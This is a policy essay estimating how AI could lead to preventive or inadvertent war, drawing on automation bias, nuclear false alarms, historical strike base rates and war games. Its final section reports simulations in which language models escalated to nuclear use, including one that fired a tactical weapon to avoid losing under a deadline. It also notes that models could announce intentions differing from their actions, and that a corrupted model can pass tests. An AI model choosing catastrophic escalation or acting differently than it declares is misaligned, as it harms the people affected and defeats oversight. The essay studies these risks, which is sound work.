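Even a good analyst may not check a machine's advice because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and leave to it judgements that a person is better placed to make. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and some without one. Those without the aid did better. People with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even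 when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The experiment shows that people can perform worse with an automated aid than without one, although the participants were not officers on nuclear watch.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of an officer who rejected a machine's warning. When the Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983, he told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Petrov had reasons to distrust the system, but an officer whose AI system had been right every day for five years would have fewer. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might leave the judgement to the machine.

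Horowitz expects the danger to change as a technology matures. Early enthusiasm produces too much trust, accidents may then produce too little, and experience eventually brings expectations closer to what the technology can do. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) gives a reason to think that language models will make this overconfidence worse. Because the models write fluently, leaders may assume that a recommendation for war comes from careful and even ethical reasoning, which Erskine and Miller believe the models don't do. Someone with a higher opinion of the models could still share their concern, since a system that usually reasons well would attract even more trust.

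The watch officer or adviser who receives the output is the person who could stop this mechanism. A person in the chain who approves every recommendation adds no protection, so the officer or adviser needs separate evidence, time to look at it and permission to disagree.

### Autonomous systems that react to each other

Some exchanges may be too fast for anyone to intervene. Erskine and Miller describe how a state might in effect delegate the start of a war to machines, through volatile interactions between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles, or through automatic responses to cyberattacks. Suppose one navy programs its underwater drones to turn towards anything that follows them, and another programs its drones to jam any vehicle within 500 metres. The first navy's drones treat jamming as an attack and fire. Each rule looks defensive by itself, but together they start a fight that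 neither navy planned.

Testing would not reliably reveal the problem, because neither navy knows the other's rules. According to AI Frontiers, opposing military AI systems will probably first meet in a live crisis, since no country will show its rivals what its systems can really do. But automation can also slow a fight down. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a report by a Harvard study group, describes warning systems that pause an engagement when they detect civilians or a humanitarian site. A navy could write a similar rule for encounters with another navy's drones, though it would have to accept losing some of its own.

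The officer who approves the rules before the drones leave port has the best chance to prevent the exchange of fire. After that, an operator may be able to recall the drones if communications work. Once the drones have fired, political leaders can still treat the episode as an accident, which should be easier if nobody has died. Under the sorting rule used here, the loss of a few drones does not count as a war.

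### Doubt about one's own systems

The crisis could be harder to contain if a government lost confidence in its own forces. Johnson describes a paradox familiar from earlier military technology. When armed forces depend on a resource an enemy can attack, both sides have a reason to move first. The enemy wants to disable the resource, and the owner wants to use it while it still works. He notes that the United States has allegedly used cyberweapons to undermine Iranian and North Korean confidence in their own nuclear forces. Military AI is another such resource. It is particularly hard to inspect after a break-in, because a corrupted model may behave normally in every test its engineers think to run.

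CSET's scenario of deliberate escalation after a compromise begins here, and so would many of the mixed cases that sabotage under MAIM might produce. The intruder's government has the first chance to prevent it, when an official decides whether to let the operation go near military networks. After the discovery, the victim's leaders can hold back if some of their forces and communications do not use the suspect software. Otherwise they must decide whether to trust weapons they cannot check, perhaps during a crisis in which Schelling's multiplier is already operating.

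### Whether accidental wars exist

Nearly all of these accounts end with somebody deciding to fight, and some historians regard that decision as the real cause. The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and, as Pottinger and Turpin report, concluded that none was accidental. Leaders often did not intend the length of the war, the bloodshed or their own defeat. Blainey also thought officers rarely started a war without authority. He named the Japanese army's seizure of Mukden in 1931 as a modern exception, but did not regard even that war as an accident.

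The First World War was long the standard example of inadvertent war. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, points out that modern research traces the war to deliberate choices, although theories of deterrence, bargaining and spiralling hostility still rely on the idea of accidental war. According to a review by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg agrees with the usual view that Germany fought a preventive war in 1914, and finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. If he is right, the First World War should be classed as a preventive war instead.

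Recent incidents support the sceptics too. An American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, yet Pottinger and Turpin see no serious possibility that either could have led to war. Lin-Greenberg notes that a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers in 2024 without starting a war between the United States and Iran.

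Schelling would have accepted much of this. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote in 1960. "Decisions cause war." He concluded that governments should constrain the decisions as well as prevent the accidents. A leader who launches missiles after a false report has made a choice, but would not have made it if the report had been accurate. The false report's role in that choice matters to anyone trying to prevent the war, whether historians call the cause an accident or a decision.

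The reply covers only errors about what is happening now, such as who fired or why the other side has gone on alert, since the sorting rule already excludes wars that begin because a government overestimates its chances of victory. Better information would have prevented a great many of those wars too, because losers seldom fight when they know they will lose. In the Hoover Institution's summary of his theory, Blainey himself traced war to conflicting estimates of bargaining power.

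Blainey's record also comes mostly from centuries in which governments had days or weeks to find out what had happened. Schelling's mechanism requires a large advantage from striking within minutes or hours, which few governments faced before nuclear missiles. The absence of accidental wars in the eighteenth century is therefore weak evidence about a leader with ten minutes to respond to a false warning of a disarming attack. The decades since 1945 are a better guide, and in that time no false alarm has led to a nuclear war. Blainey's argument is still strong evidence that an ordinary collision at sea will not lead to war.

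The possibility of accidental escalation may affect what governments choose to do, even if it never happens. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* presents a formal model in which a conventional war can escalate by accident into a nuclear exchange. This danger sometimes makes war less attractive to a challenger, so a defender can deter an attack with smaller conventional forces, but in other cases the defender needs larger ones.

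### The case that AI makes such wars less likely

Horowitz thinks some of the alarming predictions assume that armed forces are careless. Militaries want weapons that work and stay under their control, and they know that algorithms can fail. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. People make mistakes too, especially when tired or badly trained. A system that recognised a launch sooner could give a leader several more minutes to think, and one that correctly identified a harmless rocket could prevent a false alarm. Officers who distrusted such a system after an early accident might miss a chance to catch an error.

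Horowitz argues that how much risk a government takes with AI will depend on how confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. The United States has little reason to automate its warning system, but North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. The governments most likely to automate could therefore be those with the least room for error.

Automation bias can also outweigh the benefit of better detection. Suppose that a warning system produces two serious false alarms a year and its operators catch 99 per cent of them. On average, they miss 0.02 a year. A new AI system halves the number of false alarms, the usual measure of performance, but the operators come to trust it and catch only 95 per cent. They now miss 0.05 a year, two and a half times as many as before. If they had stayed as alert as they were with the old system, the figure would have fallen to 0.01.

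A commentary in AI Frontiers accepts that AI is raising the risk of nuclear war but argues that humans would start it, because leaders guard their authority too jealously to hand over such a decision. It therefore considers simulations in which language models choose nuclear war a distraction. As evidence, it cites a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It attributes the danger to arms racing, miscalculation and the shrinking time for decisions.

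Published requests would not necessarily reveal a secret programme, and there is at least one worrying precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, although Horowitz notes disagreement over how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Still, the commentary is probably right about who would give the order. Most of the theory of inadvertent escalation applies even so, because a president with sole control of nuclear weapons can still rely on a false assessment. A ban on AI launch authority also does not cover the drones and automatic cyber responses that Erskine and Miller describe, which could start the conventional war that Posen feared.

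### Measuring errors and how people catch them

Horowitz concedes that there is no empirical evidence yet to decide whether AI in nuclear systems will make war more or less likely. To get that evidence, researchers would need to study people and machines together. They would need to measure a warning system's rates of false alarms and missed attacks under conditions that resemble a crisis, with an opponent trying to deceive the system, because a low error rate in peacetime tests is a poor guide to how it would perform against deliberate deception.

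Decision time is the interval between the first credible sign of attack and the last moment a government can wait without losing its ability to retaliate. It is easy to confuse with a missile's flight time. A country with missile submarines at sea could have hours or longer to decide, while a country with a few exposed launchers may have only minutes.

Researchers would also need to know a country's alert procedures, including who can order an alert, what the rival can see of it and how it ends. Schelling worried especially about how alerts end, because when both sides are on high alert, neither wants to relax first, and the alert itself makes accidents and misunderstandings more likely. The written procedures may be secret, but exercises and past crises can show how quickly a country's forces go on alert and how long they take to stand down.

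Records of near misses are useful mainly because they show how people caught the errors. Someone noticed each mistake, often by checking a separate source or doubting a report that made no sense. Researchers could test this skill by giving watch officers identical false alarms with and without an AI assessment. They should also check whether the sources that exposed past errors still reach people directly. If an AI system now filters those sources, the historical record will make today's warning systems look safer than they are.

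## What history gives as base rates for each path

A government can launch a preventive attack only when a rival has something worth attacking, but an error can set off an inadvertent war whenever armed forces are on watch. The two base rates therefore need different denominators. For preventive attack, it is the number of rival programmes that threatened to shift the balance of power, and for inadvertent war it could be the number of false alarms, crises or years. No government is known to have gone to war to stop a rival's AI programme, so the closest record for the preventive path comes from nuclear weapons programmes.

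### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Extending the count of actual attacks to 2007 gives 16.

Most of the attacks happened during a few wars, as Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers and saboteurs tried again over the next two years. Iranian jets hit Iraq's Osirak reactor days after Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War and again in 1993, and joined Britain in further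 strikes in 1998.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, Israel's destruction of Osirak in 1981 and of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Their count omits the raids on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, although no full-scale war was under way at the time. Adding them would double the number. Peacetime strikes are the relevant ones for preventive war because a government that is already fighting is no longer deciding whether to start.

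A state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had conflicting foreign policy interests. For violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If this comes from a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, such a history multiplies the odds by about 17, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval from a little over 2 to more than 120. In 2020 Fox and colleagues got the same coefficient from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

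These predictors do not apply equally to the United States and China. The two countries have conflicting interests and fought each other in Korea, though that was more than seventy years ago. But only China is autocratic, and Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. On this record, an American attack on a Chinese programme would be more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. MAIM's proponents, however, worry mainly about a Chinese response to an American lead.

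The statistical analysis found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. But in Fuhrmann's own cases, American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they expected the military consequences to be too severe, and India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. Both findings could be right, because the statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons. They can't show how a government would weigh retaliation from a country with hundreds of warheads.

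The same record is the best available guide to how long an attack delays a programme. The raid on the Norwegian plant in November 1943 set production back by a few months. In 1991 many bombs missed their targets, and American planners did not know that some Iraqi facilities existed. The two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, caused modest delays to programmes that were still far from a bomb and depended on a single site. After Osirak, France also refused to help Iraq's programme any further. An AI programme that depended on a few large sites would be similarly exposed. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, a strike can also drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

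### The strikes on Iran

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and Iran had spread its nuclear programme over many sites, some of them possibly secret. The forecast was reasonable on the evidence and held for more than a decade.

Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and US and Israeli officials said that Israel's strikes that October destroyed a nuclear weapons research facility at Parchin. The two countries now had the history of violence that had been missing in 2012, so a forecaster who kept the predictors up to date would have raised the estimate after 2024. In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and on 22 June American forces struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran's dispersed facilities, the other reason for doubt, did not prevent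 the attack.

The 2025 strikes were preventive under the sorting rule, because they were meant to keep Iran from acquiring a weapon it did not yet have. BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) likewise groups them with the two earlier Israeli raids. American officials said the strikes set Iran back about two years, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months.

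At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), they killed Iran's supreme leader and other top officials. The choice of targets suggests aims beyond the nuclear programme, which makes this war a less clear example of prevention. It also followed the 2025 strikes so closely that counting it as a separate decision would exaggerate the evidence.

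The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and neither it nor the raid on Syria started a war. Iran, however, responded to the American strikes of 2025 by firing at a US air base in Qatar, and within nine months the region was at war. A strike on a nuclear programme can therefore be a single raid or an early round of a much longer conflict, and three targets are too few to show which is more common.

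Fuhrmann's survey allows a rough estimate of how often a government that seriously considers a peacetime attack goes through with it. If each pair of attacker and target counts once, about ten pairs never got as far as an attack outside a war:

- Egypt and Libya each considered attacking Israel's reactor at Dimona.
- India considered attacking Pakistan's programme, and Pakistan considered attacking India's.
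- The Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa and China.
- The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union, China and North Korea.
- South Korea also considered attacking North Korea.

Adding Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria gives two attacks in twelve by 2012, or 17 per cent. The Israeli and US attacks on Iran bring the count to four in fourteen, or 29 per cent, so one year's events raised the rate by more than two-thirds.

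### Great powers that considered attacking each other

Most of those cases involved a strong state and a much weaker one. Three from the Cold War more closely resemble a contest between the United States and China.

**The Soviet Union in the 1940s.** The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack before the monopoly ended, and others were still arguing for an attack in the 1950s. The government never seriously considered the idea, probably in large part because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting a war.

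**China in 1963 and 1964.** President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options Kennedy's officials considered included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. American diplomats also sounded out Moscow about action against China, without success. The Johnson administration decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

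Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in the spring of 1969, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

None of the three led to an attack, but it would be unreasonable to estimate the rate at zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a standard remedy, assuming that every possible rate is equally likely before any evidence. After s attacks in n opportunities, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 per cent.

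Most of that 20 per cent comes from the starting assumption. With no cases, Laplace's rule would give 50 per cent. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, yields 12.5 per cent from the same three cases. If the chance of attack had been 50 per cent each time, three peaceful outcomes in a row would still happen one time in eight. The chance of attack would have to exceed 63 per cent before such a run became less than 5 per cent likely.

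The three cases are not independent either. Two had the same would-be attacker and two had the same target, and Soviet leaders in 1969 knew that the Americans had let China's first test go ahead. It is also doubtful that the first case belongs on the list if the government never seriously considered an attack. Removing it would raise Laplace's estimate to 25 per cent, because there would be one fewer case of restraint, leaving two.

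The choice of reference class matters even more. Other weapons programmes also threatened to leave a superpower behind and might have provoked an attack, including the hydrogen bomb, intercontinental missiles and President Reagan's planned missile defence. If we generously counted ten such programmes, none of which led to an attack, the estimate would fall to 8 per cent.

| Reference class | Attacks | Opportunities | Observed rate | Laplace's estimate |
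|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War attacks considered against the Soviet Union and China | 0 | 3 | 0% | 20% |
| The same, without the 1940s | 0 | 2 | 0% | 25% |
| Superpower weapons programmes that threatened to shift power (illustrative) | 0 | 10 | 0% | 8% |
| Peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes seriously considered by 2012 | 2 | 12 | 17% | 21% |
| The same, with the 2025 strikes on Iran | 4 | 14 | 29% | 31% |

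Except in the row on superpower weapons programmes, these figures are estimates of the chance that a government attacks once it is seriously considering it. None of them is a yearly risk. To estimate the risk over a decade, a forecaster would also need the chance that a great power seriously considers attacking a rival's AI programme in that time. If that chance were 30 per cent, the table's rates for seriously considered attacks, which range from 20 to 31 per cent, would give a risk of between 6 and 9 per cent. That range is narrower than the evidence justifies, because the 30 per cent is a guess and the rates are very uncertain.

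### Data centres hit during the 2026 war

Drones struck data centres in the 2026 Iran war. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The drones hit the Emirati sites on 1 March, the day after the war began. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that the data centres in both countries were still offline.

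It is less certain that Iran was aiming at the data centres in March. AP attributes the strikes to Iran, but NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* points out that Amazon did not at first say whose drones they were, and AFP mentions stray weapons among the causes of damage in Gulf cities. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). This is a claim by one side in a war, but it at least indicates that by then Iran wanted people to think it was targeting data centres.

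Even if Iran hit the data centres deliberately, the strikes would be weak evidence about preventive attack. Iran was already under attack, so hitting the sites could not start a war that it might otherwise have avoided. The sites provided cloud computing to banks and other customers, and Iran had no AI lead to protect or catch up with. The closest parallel in the nuclear record is Iraq's bombing of Bushehr, which was part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy. A forecaster who counted the Gulf strikes as a successful attack on an AI programme would raise the base rate for preventive attack using a case in which nobody decided to make one.

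The strikes are better evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. AP notes that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras protect its sites from intruders, not missiles, and that large data centres are hard to hide. Fire and the water used to fight it added to the damage. However, the disruption stayed fairly local, and Amazon was able to advise customers to move their work to other regions. A single huge training run would be harder to move than a bank's website.

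### False alarms

The most direct evidence on inadvertent war comes from false warnings of attack. On 9 November 1979, a recording of a simulated missile attack went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and air defence aircraft took off in response. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites an American diplomatic account from the time, which said that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Controllers recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. A faulty computer chip caused two more American false alarms in June 1980.

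The Soviet alarm that Petrov rejected on 26 September 1983 came closer to depending on one person. The Oko satellite system had indicated five American intercontinental missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, Arab News recounts. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. He later said that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

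Nobody can know whether Stanislav Petrov's 1983 decision to report a missile warning as a false alarm prevented a retaliatory strike, as Arab News says it did. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe him, and Soviet leaders would have had to act on the report. Both were more likely than usual because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very bad.

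Later that autumn the Soviet Union took unusual readiness measures during Able Archer, a NATO command exercise. A later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, but left open how widely this fear was shared. No sensor failed, so a count of technical alarms would leave the episode out. A count of crises might include it, depending on whether a crisis that one side barely noticed qualifies.

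### Preemptive wars and the dispute over 1914

Schelling's theory suggests that governments will sometimes start wars because they fear an imminent attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked for such wars among the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980 and found only three (4.5 per cent): the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter argued that striking first is politically damaging, which makes even frightened governments reluctant to do it.

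This is strong evidence against the idea that mutual fear commonly leads to war. But it is a share of wars, not the chance that a frightened government attacks. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many times a government feared an imminent attack and held back, and nobody has a complete list of those cases. Reiter's record, like Blainey's, comes mostly from before nuclear missiles.

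Under the sorting rule, a preemptive war belongs to the inadvertent path only if the attack the government feared was not really coming. The 1967 war is hard to classify because Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, but historians disagree over whether it was about to attack. China's entry into Korea is hard to classify too, because it is also an example of inadvertent escalation by the United States.

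Scholars disagree most about 1914, and the evidence supports several readings:

- **A preventive war.** German generals knew that Russia planned to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917, and some of them said that it would be better to fight sooner. Trachtenberg accepts this view. The historian Fritz Fischer had gone further in 1961 and argued that Germany also wanted to dominate Europe.
- **A preemptive war.** Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany's plan was to defeat France before Russia was ready, so each day of waiting made the plan less likely to work. This is how Reiter classifies the war.
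- **An inadvertent war.** Austria-Hungary hoped for a local war against Serbia, and German leaders hoped that Britain would stay out. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark spreads the blame across several governments that did not foresee what they were starting.

The war of 1914 is hard to classify because the readings partly overlap. A general who wanted war before 1917 had even more reason to act once Russia mobilised. If the war is counted as preventive, Reiter's total falls to two wars in 67, or 3 per cent. Reclassifying China's entry into Korea as well would leave one in 67, or 1.5 per cent. The classification of 1914 matters more to a forecaster interested only in wars on the scale of the two world wars, because the inadvertent path accounts for either half of such wars in the twentieth century or none, depending on the reading.

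Another count, of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, combines preemptive and preventive wars, which avoids the dispute but hides a large difference. Together they make up between 19 and 33 per cent of the total, depending on the coding rules. If that count is even roughly comparable with Reiter's, preventive wars have been several times as common as preemptive ones.

### From an alarm to a war

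A false alarm causes a war only if several things go wrong in succession. With illustrative numbers, the calculation is as follows:

1. There are 2 serious false alarms a year.
2. Leaders believe 1 per cent of them.
3. In 10 per cent of those cases, they respond with force.
4. In 50 per cent of those cases, the fighting grows into war.

The yearly chance is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The first number has some support, at least for around 1980, when the United States alone had three serious alarms in seven months. The other three are guesses. Raising the chances of belief and of force to 3 and 30 per cent would increase the result to 0.9 per cent a year, while cutting them to 0.3 and 3 per cent would reduce it to 0.009 per cent. The record of alarms can't rule out either result, although the higher is a hundred times the lower.

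The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. The 10 per cent must apply to leaders who already believe the alarm, and they are most likely to believe it when relations are bad, so a figure based on how leaders usually react in a calm year would be too low. For the same reason, a year with a serious crisis may carry much more of the risk than twenty quiet ones, and the average of 0.1 per cent would not describe either kind of year well.

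A simpler approach is to count years. About eighty years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been constant, a shortcut called the rule of three puts its upper limit at 3/80, or about 3.75 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would have been only about 5 per cent.

The limit excludes very high estimates but does little to help choose among the plausible ones. A yearly chance of war of 0.1 per cent would give a 92 per cent chance of no war in eighty years, and a yearly chance of 1 per cent would still give 45 per cent. The long peace is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, which is weak evidence for choosing between risks that differ by a factor of ten. Rendall and colleagues say that nuclear deterrence is nearly certain to fail in the long run. That is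 compatible with even the lower figure, but the chance of at least one war would then take about 3,000 years to reach 95 per cent.

The limit also applies to nuclear war from any cause, so it cannot show how much of the risk belongs to each path. It does not cover conventional war between great powers. China and the United States fought in Korea from 1950, and if that war counts as inadvertent, there has been one such war in about eighty years. Laplace's rule would then give (1 + 1)/(80 + 2), or 2.4 per cent a year. Without Korea it would give 1.2 per cent. Both figures are far above the 0.1 per cent from the chain of alarms, partly because many inadvertent wars would not start with a false warning of missiles and partly because Laplace's starting assumption still has a large effect after eighty years.

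### Secret cases, survivors and near misses

Secrecy can bias the estimated rate of preventive attack in either direction. A bombed reactor is hard to hide, but a government that considers an attack and drops it may keep the plan secret for decades. The count of known cases of restraint is therefore probably too low, which makes the rate of attack look too high. Covert sabotage makes the rate look too low, because a count of bombings leaves it out. One example is Stuxnet, malicious code that damaged Iranian centrifuges before 2011 and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It resembles the actions proposed under MAIM more closely than any air raid does.

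The best evidence on false alarms comes from the United States, which investigated some of its failures and published the findings. The Soviet Union kept the Petrov incident secret, and it became widely known only after the Cold War. Outsiders know very little about alarms in China, Pakistan or North Korea. An estimate based on the known cases may therefore describe the American warning system around 1980 better than the system most likely to fail today.

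Survivorship bias is a problem mainly for the largest wars. Nobody would be calculating base rates after a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation, so anyone who does calculate them will find that no such war has happened, whatever the risk was. A limited nuclear exchange or a conventional war between great powers would leave people to study it, so the absence of these smaller wars is more informative than the absence of the largest one, although estimates often treat them alike.

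Motives are disputed on both paths, and governments have reasons to misdescribe them. A state that attacks to weaken a rival may say that an attack on it was imminent, since international law is more favourable to preemption than to preventive war. How a war is classified may also depend on which documents survive. Trachtenberg and Reiter disagree about which of Germany's fears mattered most, not about when Russia mobilised, so new evidence about troop movements would not settle their dispute.

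Newly discovered near misses can leave the estimated yearly risk of war unchanged. If there were 2 serious alarms a year for eighty years and none led to war, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance of war at about 1.9 per cent per alarm. If archives showed that there had been 4 a year, the limit per alarm would fall to about 0.9 per cent, because people had caught twice as many errors, but the yearly limit would remain 3.75 per cent. The extra alarms would show that the sensors were worse and the safeguards better than people had believed, and the effects of these two findings on the yearly risk can offset each other.

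A near miss should raise the estimate if it shows how few safeguards were left. In 1979 several safeguards held. The checks worked within minutes, the aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and the strategic forces stayed at their normal alert level. Petrov had far less to rely on when he rejected the warning in 1983. His superiors might still have stopped the error, but the first safeguard depended on his judgement about how many missiles an American attack would involve. If the satellites had reported five hundred missiles instead of five, the same reasoning would have led him to believe the warning.

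## War games and simulations

The chain from a false alarm to a war depends in part on how often leaders who believe a warning respond with force. Archives cannot settle that question, but a war game can produce a figure. Organisers put players in an invented crisis, give them certain information and record what they choose. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe such games as a way to draw out human judgement where data are scarce, since there has been no nuclear war between states to observe.

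A war game can show what players choose under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. Suppose that 8 of 20 teams order an attack after hearing that a rival is a month away from AGI. If real leaders behaved like the players and faced such a moment once a decade, the risk of attack would be about 4 per cent a year. At once a century, it would be 0.4 per cent.

### Payne's tournament of language models

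The best-known recent games had no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

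On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The lowest nuclear option, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, scored 125, and the lowest that involved firing a nuclear weapon at the enemy scored 450. The models read descriptions of the actions but never saw the scores.

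The percentages below are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | "Tactical use" (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

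Press accounts disagree about what happened in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's own release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives that figure for nuclear signalling. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by reporting that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts the use of tactical nuclear weapons at about 75 per cent.

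Payne's paper reports that both sides signalled in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached 450 or above in 95 per cent (20 of 21). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Live Science's figure is close to 76 per cent, the average of the three models' separate rates. That average measures how often a given player reached 450 or above, which is bound to be lower than how often at least one of two players did.

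The higher figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Two of the options above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities, so a player who jumped straight to a threat counts under "tactical use". Payne mentions three occasions on which a player made such a threat when no one had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these happened in three different games and nobody fired later, players used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81 per cent. The true figure is therefore between 81 and 95 per cent.

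Counting the games that included nuclear use also makes it look more routine than it was, because the average game had two players and about 16 turns, so even a fairly rare choice was likely to occur at least once. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if every player had also made such a choice on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or 11 per cent.

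### Deadlines and the decision to act now

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew, although half of these ended early because one side won outright. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. If the two kinds of game were equivalent, a difference this large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

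GPT-5.2 was the only restrained model in games without a deadline, with an average action score of 78. In games with a deadline, its score rose to 200, close to the other two models' scores, which hardly changed. Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180.

This result bears more directly on preventive attack, although commentators usually cite it as evidence that AI will escalate a crisis. In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits that, according to their briefing, would decide technological leadership for the next generation. Whichever side held more territory on turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It explained that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

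GPT-5.2 read the position correctly, with no false alarm, and acted because waiting would leave it permanently worse off. The declining state in Powell's model reasons the same way. King's College London calls the effect of the deadlines a "now-or-never" dynamic, and a government watching a rival's decisive training run would face something similar. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides in the mineral game were already fighting. GPT-5.2 widened a war to avoid a lasting loss, whereas a president who bombed a data centre would be starting one.

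Payne's scenarios in fact represent several different routes to war, and the overall figure of 95 per cent mixes them together.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the players were told | Nearest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies will defect if you back down | Neither |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | One side is rising and the other declining | Preventive |
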